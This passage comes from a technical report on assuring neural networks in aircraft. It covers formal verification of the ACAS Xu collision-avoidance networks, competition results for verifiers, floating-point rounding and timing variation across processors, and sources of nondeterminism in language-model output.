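A verification program, or verifier, looks for an x between −90 and 90 for which y is more than 90. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample. If it shows that no such x exists, it has proved the property.

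The ReLU units make the search difficult. Each is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. Once the verifier assumes one or the other for every unit, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can solve. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | What follows | Can y exceed 90? |
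|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x is 0 or more, y = x | No, because x is at most 90 |
| inactive | active | x is 0 or less, y = −x | No, because x is at least −90 |
| active | active | x = 0, y = 0 | No |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0, y = 0 | No |

No case allows a violation, so the property holds for every x in the range, including untested values. With the wrong weight of 3, the second row would read y = −3x, which exceeds 90 whenever x is below −30. The verifier would return a counterexample such as x = −40, where y is 120, and so reveal the fault that the full-coverage test missed.

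Each unit doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every such network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In practice, a verifier can avoid checking most of the cases.

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method to ReLUs. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the ReLU of its input, then repairs the mismatch. In their example, the algorithm checks whether x can lie between 0 and 1 while y lies between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at zero. It raises y to 0.5 to bring it into range, then the output of h₁ to 0.5 so that y equals the sum of the hidden units' outputs, then the input of h₁, and finally x. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution, found without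 splitting any unit into cases. In their experiments, the program split a unit only after repairing it five times.

Reluplex also computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's sum. If the bounds show that a sum cannot be negative, the unit must be active and needs no split. In experiments on networks with 300 ReLUs, splitting about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to resolve all the others.

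Newer verifiers rely even more on bounds. In the small network, if x is anywhere from −90 to 90, each hidden unit outputs between 0 and 90, so y is between 0 and 180. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 90. If the verifier splits the range of x at zero, one hidden unit outputs zero in each half, and y is at most 90 in both. The best-known tool of this type, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate much tighter bounds and splits the problem only where those bounds are still too loose.

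### The collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It is a version of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, which large commercial aircraft have to carry. ACAS Xu gives one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3 degrees.

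Developers first built ACAS Xu around a lookup table that gave an advisory for each combination of sensor measurements. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce it. To make each lookup faster, they replaced the network with 45 smaller ones, which together need less than three megabytes.

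Seven quantities determine the advisory: the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers fixed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and gives a score for each possible advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

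Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because a faulty advisory could lie between any two simulated points. They first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the five, the commercial solver Gurobi, answered three.

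They then wrote ten properties the system should have. The fifth, for example, covers an intruder that is 250 to 400 feet away, between 0.2 and 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left, and heading almost exactly the opposite way. The system's own aircraft flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at up to 400. For every combination of values in these ranges, "strong right" must have the lowest score.

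| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays under a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
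| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
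| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, Katz and colleagues proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and got no answer for five. For every property, the depth of nested splits averaged at most 69 out of 300 units, so Reluplex examined only a tiny part of the theoretical number of cases.

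The counterexample for property 8 revealed a real error. For that input, the network's advisory differed from the lookup table's, and it would differ in the same way every time. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues wrote that the developers would correct it by retraining.

Thirty-five networks violated Property 2, but on reflection the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable, which meant that the engineers' idea of correct behaviour needed revising rather than the networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, they may continue it even when the intruder is far away.

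Katz and colleagues also tested one network's sensitivity to small input changes, which is among the characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to specify. At each of five input points, they asked whether any small shift in the inputs could change the advisory. At one point, they proved that no shift of up to 0.025 in each input could do so, but found a shift within 0.05 that did. At another, they proved that no shift of up to 0.1 could, and the proof took four hours. Testing random shifts could have found the change of advisory, but could not have proved that no shift within a given range causes one.

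The proofs cover only the networks' advisories, not the flights that follow from them. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of when collisions can occur, to show that following the advisories avoids collisions. They did not claim a complete guarantee because they ran Reluplex in rounded arithmetic, and rounding can invalidate a proof. Later work on ACAS Xu put the networks inside a hybrid design with a safety net.

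### What the tools could handle in 2025 and 2026

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won in 2026.

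The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights each, are now among the competition's small networks. The organisers set 186 problems on them, using the ten properties from 2017, and allowed 116 seconds for each problem. Some of the original proofs had taken days. MathWorks, the maker of the engineering software MATLAB, has included a worked example on these networks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, since its first release of 2026. An avionics engineer can now try such proofs with a commercial product instead of a research prototype.

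The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million weights and about 150,000 inputs, but in some of the problems only one pixel varies. The difficulty depends on how many inputs vary, and how far, as well as on the size of the network. The competition therefore doesn't show that the tools can prove everything an engineer would like to know about a network of this size.

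A test of six other image classifiers shows the present limits better. Their developer used certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image, for 10,000 test images per network, to establish whether any small change to the pixels could alter the classification. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5 per cent, and on 14 per cent for the worst network. One of the classifiers labelled 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, but the label was both correct and provably stable for only 66 per cent. When larger changes to the pixels were allowed, a network trained for them gave correct and provably stable labels for about 35 per cent.

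Engineers would also need evidence about the verifier, because they would rely on its output. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers and others with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months, largely by directing an AI coding assistant. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. One competing tool reports properties as proved on the basis of sampling, which its developer describes as unsound.

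### When nobody can write the property down

Durand and colleagues object that formal verifiers are slow, work only on small networks of simple design, and do not scale to real aerospace models. They propose a statistical method instead, using the example of a system that finds the runway in camera images. Two of them worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, so they wanted a method that would suit such a product.

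Part of this objection is out of date. The 2026 tools handle many kinds of layer besides ReLUs, and Collins Aerospace has contributed networks with up to 262,000 weights that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. These networks have 400 to 800 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu. The number of inputs is still a serious obstacle for networks that process camera images, because a verifier has to consider every combination of pixel values in the range.

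Researchers have found a partial way round this. One set of problems in the competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The researchers placed a second network in front of it to generate the images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that the real camera's images are similar enough.

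The second part of the objection, that someone has to write the property down, is harder to answer. Engineers mostly use neural networks for tasks whose rules they cannot write, and Delseny and colleagues list the difficulty of specifying such tasks among the main challenges for certification. The researchers misjudged property 2 even for ACAS Xu, which was an unusually favourable case. Its inputs are physical quantities that an engineer can reason about, and the lookup table already gave an answer for every situation.

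For formal proof, the classifier in the cockpit assistant falls somewhere between ACAS Xu and a camera system. Its inputs include speed and height, so the developer could require that no track faster than 400 knots ever gets the label "helicopter". That requirement combines an input range with a condition on the outputs, so a verifier could try to prove it. The proof would be hard because every other input could take any value in the operational design domain. Property 7 of ACAS Xu was similarly broad, and Reluplex could not settle it. The requirement to label airliners correctly in 99 cases out of 100 can't be written in this form, because nobody can state the ranges of speed, height and echo strength that make a track an airliner. That is largely why the aircraft needs a neural network.

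Developers can still prove useful properties without a complete definition of the task. The Collins problems include a monotonicity property, which requires the estimate of a component's remaining life to move in the expected direction when a measurement changes. The competition's new property format can also describe two networks at once, so a developer could state that a version of the classifier compressed for the avionics processor must agree with the original to within a given margin. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods as one of several acceptable means of compliance.

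Proofs of this kind are far out of reach for the assistant's language model. The competition's problems on transformers, the type of network that language models use, involve image classifiers with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, shrunk because full-sized ones were too hard to verify. Large language models have billions of weights. Researchers have instead verified small networks that sort sentences into two classes, after a language model has turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The proof covers a box in this 30-dimensional space that contains many rewordings of a sentence, but it does not show that a new rewording will fall inside the box, because that depends on the language model.

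The most widely used property, local robustness, can be stated without defining an airliner. The developer takes a recorded track and proves that no small change in the measurements alters its label. This shows that similar tracks are classified correctly only if the original label was right. If the classifier labels a new type of drone "helicopter", a verifier may well produce a correct proof that every similar track also gets that label.

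## What measurements on processors show about rounding and timing

The proofs described so far treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic. A real processor rounds its results, so the network's scores can differ slightly from the formula's. The processor also often shares its memory with other programs, so the time it needs can vary. Researchers have measured both effects, though mostly on commercial computers rather than avionics.

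### Why the order of additions matters

Neural networks commonly calculate in 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has an exponent and 24 significant binary digits, equivalent to about seven decimal digits. Around 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can store are 8 apart. The processor therefore cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000, so the same three numbers can give two answers:

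(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0
1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

A program that adds in the first order gets 0 every time, so it is repeatable. The answer changes only if the order changes, and fast processors routinely change it. To add a long list of numbers, a processor with vector instructions keeps 4, 8 or 16 running totals and combines them at the end. The table shows the results for the list 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000, 1, whose exact sum is 2.

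| How the processor adds the list | Result |
|---|---|
| One running total, from first to last | 1 |
| Two running totals, one for the odd positions and one for the even | 2 |
| Neighbouring pairs first, then the two pair totals | 0 |

The numbers in this list are extreme. The products that a unit in a trained network adds up are usually much closer in size, so changing the order of addition tends to affect only the last few digits of the sum.

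A fused multiply-add also changes results. This single instruction multiplies two numbers, adds a third, and rounds only once. Suppose a calculator that keeps three significant digits computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. With a fused multiply-add, it gets 0.0088. A compiler may use the fused instruction wherever the processor has one, and many compilers offer a "fast math" option that lets them reorder additions. Two builds of the same source code can therefore produce different scores.

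Developers usually call a library of ready-made routines for a network's arithmetic. Many libraries check the processor when they start and select a routine that suits it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes this for graphics processors (GPUs), whose libraries choose among many matrix-multiplication routines and may use different ones on different GPU generations. Newer Nvidia GPUs also have circuits for matrix arithmetic called tensor cores. Their internal rounding varies between generations, and Nvidia does not officially document it.

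When the maintenance crew in the earlier example replaced the assistant's processor, they may have changed the number of running totals, the use of fused instructions and the library's choice of routine all at once. Such changes would be enough to alter the airliner score in its seventh decimal place.

### How far one network's outputs differ

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, compared a clothing-picture classifier's outputs on two Intel processors and one AMD processor. For one picture, the score for "Shirt" was 0.98742348 on both Intel processors and 0.98742346 on the AMD processor. The researchers then searched for a picture whose label would depend on the processor. They found one that the classifier labelled "Shirt" with a score of 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and "Coat" with 0.49999996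 on the AMD processor.

In their main experiment, Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory, using the same weights, inputs and software version. A single network given the same input produced up to 26 different sets of final scores. Results differed among the 64 systems without a GPU, but each system reproduced its own results exactly. On the 11 systems with GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same machine.

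On ordinary processors, results differed mainly because of the width of the vector instructions, which sets the number of running totals. The number of cores also mattered. As the software divided the work among more cores, each share became too small for the widest instructions, and processors that had given different results began to match. Nine processor families gave five different results with two cores each, but only three with 16 or more. A replacement chip from the same family could therefore change a network's scores just because it has more cores.

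The GPUs varied because of how the software chose its algorithms. Before the first inference, it timed each available algorithm once for every layer, on random data, and kept the fastest. Other traffic in the computer could change which one was fastest. On one Nvidia P100, 33 fresh starts led to six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs. When the researchers controlled for the causes they had found, outputs on GPUs were repeatable too. This agrees with *Accelerating the Mitigation*, which states that a single GPU typically guarantees the same result from run to run.

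*OPEN-1B* (2026), a study of auditable training runs, distinguishes repeatability on one machine from bit-for-bit agreement across different machines. Engineers need repeatability to replay a fault that occurred on an aircraft. Agreement across machines matters when a developer moves a network from the training computers to the avionics, or when a fleet contains two versions of the same unit.

More recent measurements cover small processors like those in embedded devices. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards with three types of ARM processor. With the default library, each of the 1,000 test images gave identical outputs on all four boards. Switching one board to a different library changed all 1,000 outputs but none of the labels. On average, about 15 of the 23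 binary digits stored after the leading one still agreed, or four or five decimal digits.

On a sample of 50 images, the results agreed to fewer than three binary digits on average after the first layer but to about 15 at the output, so the differences did not build up through the network. This is probably because later layers discard information, by replacing negative sums with zero or by keeping only the largest of several values. Schlögl and colleagues saw a similar recovery after ReLUs, and in one layer two different results became identical again.

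Both groups used image classifiers and commercial software, so their figures do not apply to a radar classifier on an avionics processor. The causes still apply, and the finding that natural inputs rarely change label probably does too. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) reached the same conclusion for medical images: a numerical difference is harmless if the leading class is well ahead, and becomes visible when it changes which class leads.

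### The margin test

A simple calculation shows when the leading class is far enough ahead. Suppose that moving the cockpit classifier from one processor to another can change each score by at most e. On the first processor the winning label has the score s₁ and some other label has s₂. On the second processor, the winner's score is at least s₁ − e and the other's is at most s₂ + e. The winner's lead is therefore at least

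(s₁ − e) − (s₂ + e) = (s₁ − s₂) − 2e

If the lead s₁ − s₂ is more than 2e for every other label, the winner stays ahead and the label cannot change.

If e = 0.00001, a track needs a lead of 0.00002 to pass the test. A track with 0.92 for "airliner" and 0.05 for "fighter" has a lead of 0.87 and passes. A track with 0.400004 for "airliner" and 0.400001 for "fighter" has a lead of 0.000003 and fails, which means only that the test cannot rule out a change of label.

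The developer can run the test on every recorded track and count the failures. The aircraft's software can also apply it in flight and show "unidentified" when the lead is too small. Two processors might still disagree about whether a track is unidentified, but they could never show two different labels for it. If one shows "airliner", the lead on that processor is more than 2e, so "airliner" must also lead on the other.

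Finding e is difficult. Replaying 10,000 tracks on both processors gives the largest difference among those tracks, but other tracks might differ more. An engineer can instead calculate a bound by adding up the worst effects of rounding in every operation, layer by layer. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the result of an ordinary operation by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. The bound is reliable if the processor follows the standard rounding rules, but it is usually much larger than any difference that occurs in practice, so more tracks fail the test.

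### When rounding breaks a proof

A formal proof about a network can fail in the same way. If a verifier uses exact arithmetic and proves local robustness by a margin of only one ten-millionth, rounding on the actual computer may be enough to change the label.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a program can label a slightly changed image differently from the original even when a verifier has declared that no such image exists. They trained two networks to resist small changes in the pixels, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and checked them with a verifier called MIPVerify. For each network, they took 32 images that the verifier had declared robust and adjusted the brightness of each until the verifier only just accepted it. They then searched for small changes to these images that made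 the actual program give a different label.

They repeated this with five implementations of the same arithmetic, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, and at least once for every implementation. The most vulnerable was a fast algorithm that rounds less accurately, where they succeeded in 32 of 64 cases.

These images lay on the edge of what the verifier would accept, so such failures are rare in practice, but they still invalidate the proof. CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, accepted 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the adjusted ones, so the looser bounds happened to prevent these failures. Jia and Rinard reject the obvious fix of verifying a slightly larger range of inputs than is claimed, because nobody has shown how much larger the range must be.

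In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested ten set-ups of well-known verifiers on networks deliberately built to behave differently when the order or precision of the arithmetic changed. Every set-up wrongly approved at least some of these networks. A developer's own classifier would not be built this way, but the experiment shows that these verifiers do not check the computation that the aircraft will perform. The researchers also proved that one common method of calculating bounds is reliable if the deployed program always adds in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding.

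Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, developed a repair that amounts to a rigorous margin test. His program calculates how fast a lead can shrink as the input changes and multiplies this by the size of the change that the proof has to cover. It then adds a proven bound on the rounding errors, both for the input and for every other input in the range. It accepts the input only if the lead is larger than the total.

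Murray first checked whether the repair was necessary. An earlier certifier that worked in exact arithmetic had accepted inputs whose certificates rounding could invalidate, but only for input changes of about two millionths or less. At the ranges people normally use, he found no such case among the ordinary test images. The earlier certificates held for those images because the rounding errors happened to be tiny, which the certifier had not checked.

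The repair had little effect on the share of certified inputs for five of Murray's six networks, but reduced it by 27.2 percentage points for the sixth, which classifies small colour photographs. Measuring that network at higher precision before deployment recovered more than half of the loss in inputs that were both certified and correctly labelled. Certifying one input took a few milliseconds on a laptop. The method assumes standard rounding and does not yet cover fused operations or hardware-specific routines. The program that ran the tests was also separate from the formally checked theory behind it.

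Another approach is to verify the C program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on 912 neural-network problems of this kind. ESBMC solved 162 without a mistake and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC answered 371 correctly but 121 wrongly.

Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic, so developers who use it to prove something about the cockpit classifier have to account for rounding themselves. For example, to show that no track faster than 400 knots gets the label "helicopter", they could prove a slightly stronger property, that for every such track some other label outscores "helicopter" by more than 2e, where e bounds the difference between the scores from the exact formula and those from the aircraft's processor. The proof would then apply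 to the aircraft too, provided that e is a proven bound and that rounding inside the verifier has not invalidated the proof.

### Why the same computation takes different times

Timing varies for reasons unrelated to rounding. One is the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor that holds recently used data. The processor reads the weights quickly if they are in the cache, and otherwise has to fetch them from the much slower main memory. Whether they are in the cache depends on which programs ran before. On a multi-core chip, programs on other cores run at the same time and often share part of the cache and the bus to main memory. A moving-map program loading terrain on one core can therefore delay a classifier on another, even though the two never exchange data.

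Engineers need the worst-case execution time, which averages do not give. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's small classifier took 0.19 to 2.4 milliseconds per image on average, depending on the board and the library. On the fastest board, the processor reached 88 to 91 °C during long runs of a larger network, and the timing varied while the outputs stayed the same. Engineers can estimate the worst case by measuring many runs under heavy load and adding a safety margin. They can also use a static analysis tool, which works out the slowest route through the program from a model of the processor, without running it.

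A neural network suits the second method well. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so one inference takes about 13,000 multiplications, nearly as many additions, and 300 ReLUs, whatever the input. The program reads the same addresses in the same order every time. The ReLU doesn't have to cause a branch either, because many processors can take the larger of two numbers in one instruction. By contrast, the work in a conventional program that matches radar echoes to tracks depends on how many aircraft are nearby and how close together they are, so the engineer has to find the worst combination.

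Larger networks have less of this advantage. The weights of an ACAS Xu network take up about 52 kilobytes in 32-bit numbers and may fit in a cache. The 138 million weights of VGG16, the largest network in the verification competition, take up about 550 megabytes, so most of them have to cross the shared bus during every inference, and other programs can delay them there.

The language model also does a fixed amount of work at each step if its software always processes the same length of text. But it runs the network once for each word or word fragment in its answer, and the length of the answer isn't known in advance. The developer can bound the total time by limiting that length. For example, if each step takes at most 40 milliseconds, an answer limited to 50 steps takes at most 2 seconds.

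GPUs are harder to analyse. Their internal schedulers set the order in which thousands of small tasks run, and manufacturers publish little about the rules. On many embedded chips, the GPU also shares the main memory with the ordinary cores. If the software picks its algorithms by timing them at start-up, as it did in Schlögl and colleagues' experiment, both the running time and the scores can change from one start to the next. Engineers usually have to rely on measurement because they lack the information needed for static analysis.

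### What the authorities ask of multi-core chips

EASA and the FAA address shared caches and buses in guidance that does not mention neural networks. EASA published AMC 20-193 in 2022, and the FAA followed with the matching AC 20-193 in January 2024. The guidance applies to chips with at least two active cores that host functions at assurance levels A to C.

The applicant has to identify the interference channels, which are the shared parts of the chip through which software on one core can affect software on another. For each channel, the applicant has to choose a way to limit the effect and verify that it works. The applicant also has to show that the programs' total demand for shared resources never exceeds what the chip can supply, and that every program works correctly and finishes in time while all the others run in the final configuration. If the applicant shows that the platform robustly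 separates programs in both memory and time, engineers may determine each program's worst-case time separately.

Collins Aerospace obtained approval in 2024 for a cockpit display with a multi-core processor. The approval did not concern machine learning, but an applicant would make the same kind of timing argument for a classifier running on one of the cores.

### Engineering controls and what they cost

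The most thorough way to control numerical variation is to replace floating-point numbers with integers. The developer chooses a scale for each layer and stores each weight as a whole number, usually from −127 to 127. With a scale of 1/127, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47. The processor multiplies these integers and adds the products in a 32-bit integer without rounding, so the order of the additions makes no difference as long as the total fits.

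Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra proved that a sum of up to 131,072 products always fits on ARM processors. The longest sum in the networks they tested had 2,048 products. Once they had converted their small classifier to integers, it gave identical outputs on all boards and with both libraries. Two larger image classifiers also gave identical outputs on two types of processor for all 500 test images.

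However, the conversion changes the network. The integer and floating-point versions of the small classifier gave different labels for 27 of 1,000 images, and those of the two larger classifiers differed on 40 and 34 of 500. The changed labels were not necessarily errors, and for the small classifier they were concentrated among images on which it had low confidence. But the developer has to measure performance again on the integer version, which is the sort of evidence that EASA's objective on model conversion requires.

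Integer arithmetic can also give different results on different chips. Some Intel and AMD processors add pairs of products in a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold more than 32,767. The sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900 is too large, so the processor stores 32,767 instead, and the final result depends on which products it paired. Newer instructions avoid this.

A developer who prefers floating-point numbers can fix the order of operations in the program. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that rewrites common network operations so that they add in the same order on different hardware. TensorFlow, which Schlögl and colleagues used in their experiment, has a setting that makes a GPU take the first available algorithm instead of the fastest. Different GPUs may still support different algorithms, so this setting helps more with repeatability than with agreement between machines. Schlögl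 and colleagues expect a loss of speed to be almost unavoidable, but a fixed order gives a verifier a definite computation to reason about.

A code generator can produce a program with a fixed order of operations and predictable timing. ACETONE, which De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues presented in 2022, generates C code from the description of a trained network. The code consists of loops of known length, which suits worst-case execution time analysis, but it is slower than a library tuned for one processor. The generator is a tool in the sense of DO-330, so the developer has to qualify it or check its output. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) extends the approach to several cores, where the developer also has to plan which core computes which part of the network, and when.

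The generator needs an exact description of the network, which a file saved by training software may not provide. For example, if the conversion to integers produces 2.5, one program may round it to 2 and another to 3, and both may follow a loosely worded definition of "round". The draft standard ED-324 therefore relies on a model description precise enough for an implementer to reproduce the trained network's behaviour. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes how to preserve the network's exact meaning when implementing that description on the aircraft's processor.

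The SONNX group is preparing a version of ONNX for safety-related systems, with unambiguous definitions of the operations. ONNX is a widely used format for exchanging trained networks. The SONNX version offers fewer operations because the group has to specify each one in detail, and a developer who needs an unusual layer would have to specify it alone.

A description cannot replace tests on the target hardware. The developer replays the recorded tracks on the avionics processor, with the final compiler and libraries, and compares the scores with those of the trained network. In the same runs, the developer counts the tracks that fail the margin test and measures inference time under load. The tests are slow, and the developer has to repeat at least some of them after every hardware change.

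These measurements can also mislead. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra once set their software to use a particular library, but it silently used the default one. They had compared the default library with itself and had to discard the result. A test record should therefore state which routines ran.

Partitioning mainly controls timing. The operating system gives each program its own region of memory and its own time slots, so a faulty or busy program cannot take resources from the others. If the classifier has a 20-millisecond slot and finishes in 8, the other 12 are often wasted. On a multi-core chip, time slots alone are not enough to control timing, because a program on another core may be using the bus during the same 20 milliseconds. The developer may have to limit how much memory traffic each core can cause, or leave some cores idle while critical software runs, which gives up some of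 the chip's performance.

### A familiar problem for avionics engineers

Avionics engineers dealt with rounding and timing long before they considered neural networks. The conventional warning function that sounds a tone when a track is within ten miles has the same weakness as the classifier. If the true distance is very close to ten miles, one processor may calculate 9.9999999 and sound the tone, while another calculates 10.000001 and stays silent. The function can still be certified. Engineers decide how much error it can tolerate and show that the program stays within that limit. Some flight-control systems run the same function on different types of processor and compare the results within a tolerance rather than digit by digit.

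Neural networks do make some of this work harder. An engineer can trace the rounding by hand through a control formula with twenty operations, but not through a network with millions, so the evidence has to come from measurement or from a program such as Murray's. Unlike conventional flight code, a network also starts out on a training computer with entirely different hardware.

The cockpit classifier could run in integer arithmetic on an ordinary core, with a fixed sequence of operations and its own time slot. Its numerical and timing variation would then need the same kind of evidence under DO-178C as any other airborne program's. The language model is a harder case because it may need a GPU to answer quickly enough, and reading its weights would occupy the shared memory bus almost continuously. If it ran on a shared server instead, its scores could also depend on which other requests the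 server was handling at the time.

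## What experiments on language models show about random output

The answers of the cockpit assistant's language model can vary in a way the classifier's output cannot, because software picks each word using a list of probabilities and may pick at random.

### How chance enters an answer

At each step the network computes a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If token i has the score yᵢ, and the vocabulary has N tokens, the probability of token i is

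pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / [exp(y₁ / T) + exp(y₂ / T) + … + exp(y_N / T)]

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the pilot asks which track is closest, and only three tokens could begin the answer: "Track" with a score of 2, "The" with 1 and "Closest" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponentials are taken, which widens the gaps between them.

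| Temperature | "Track" | "The" | "Closest" | Chance that two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

At any other temperature, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator. At temperature 1, it picks "Track" if the number is below 0.67, "The" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "Closest" if it is higher. The chosen token becomes part of the text, so a draw that picks a different token changes the input to every later step.

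As in training, the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. If the first number is 0.80, the answer begins with "The" every time an engineer replays the question with that seed. With a recorded seed and fixed arithmetic, the language model is again a function of the conversation and the seed.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define this idea formally in *Vosti*. Given the same weights, hardware and software configuration, two requests with the same text and the same starting state of the generator must produce scores that are identical to the last bit, and identical tokens at every position both runs reach.

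Many services add hidden text to the user's question, and that text may include the current date. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports identical outputs from run to run once that date was held fixed. The paper describes standard language models as, strictly speaking, deterministic functions, and suggests "practical non-determinism" as a better name for the variation that users see. An engineer replaying the assistant's answer would likewise have to restore the time, position and radar picture that the software had passed to the model along with the question.

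Testers who control the seed can also repeat a test exactly, but a pass with one seed does not guarantee a pass with another.

### Why answers still differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same question should always get the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. They asked each model eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some sets, the best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher than the worst.

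Much of the variation was only in the wording, and longer answers varied more. One set of questions asked the model to pick the humorous alteration of a film title or band name. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95 per cent of these questions, but its full text was never identical across all ten. On college mathematics, it chose the same option in every run for only half the questions.

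Atil and colleagues could not inspect the servers, which other companies ran. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its results were repeatable. They suspected that the results from the servers varied because the servers processed different users' requests together.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a GPU gave the same result every time when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data. This counts against the explanation many engineers had given for random output, that a GPU's thousands of cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

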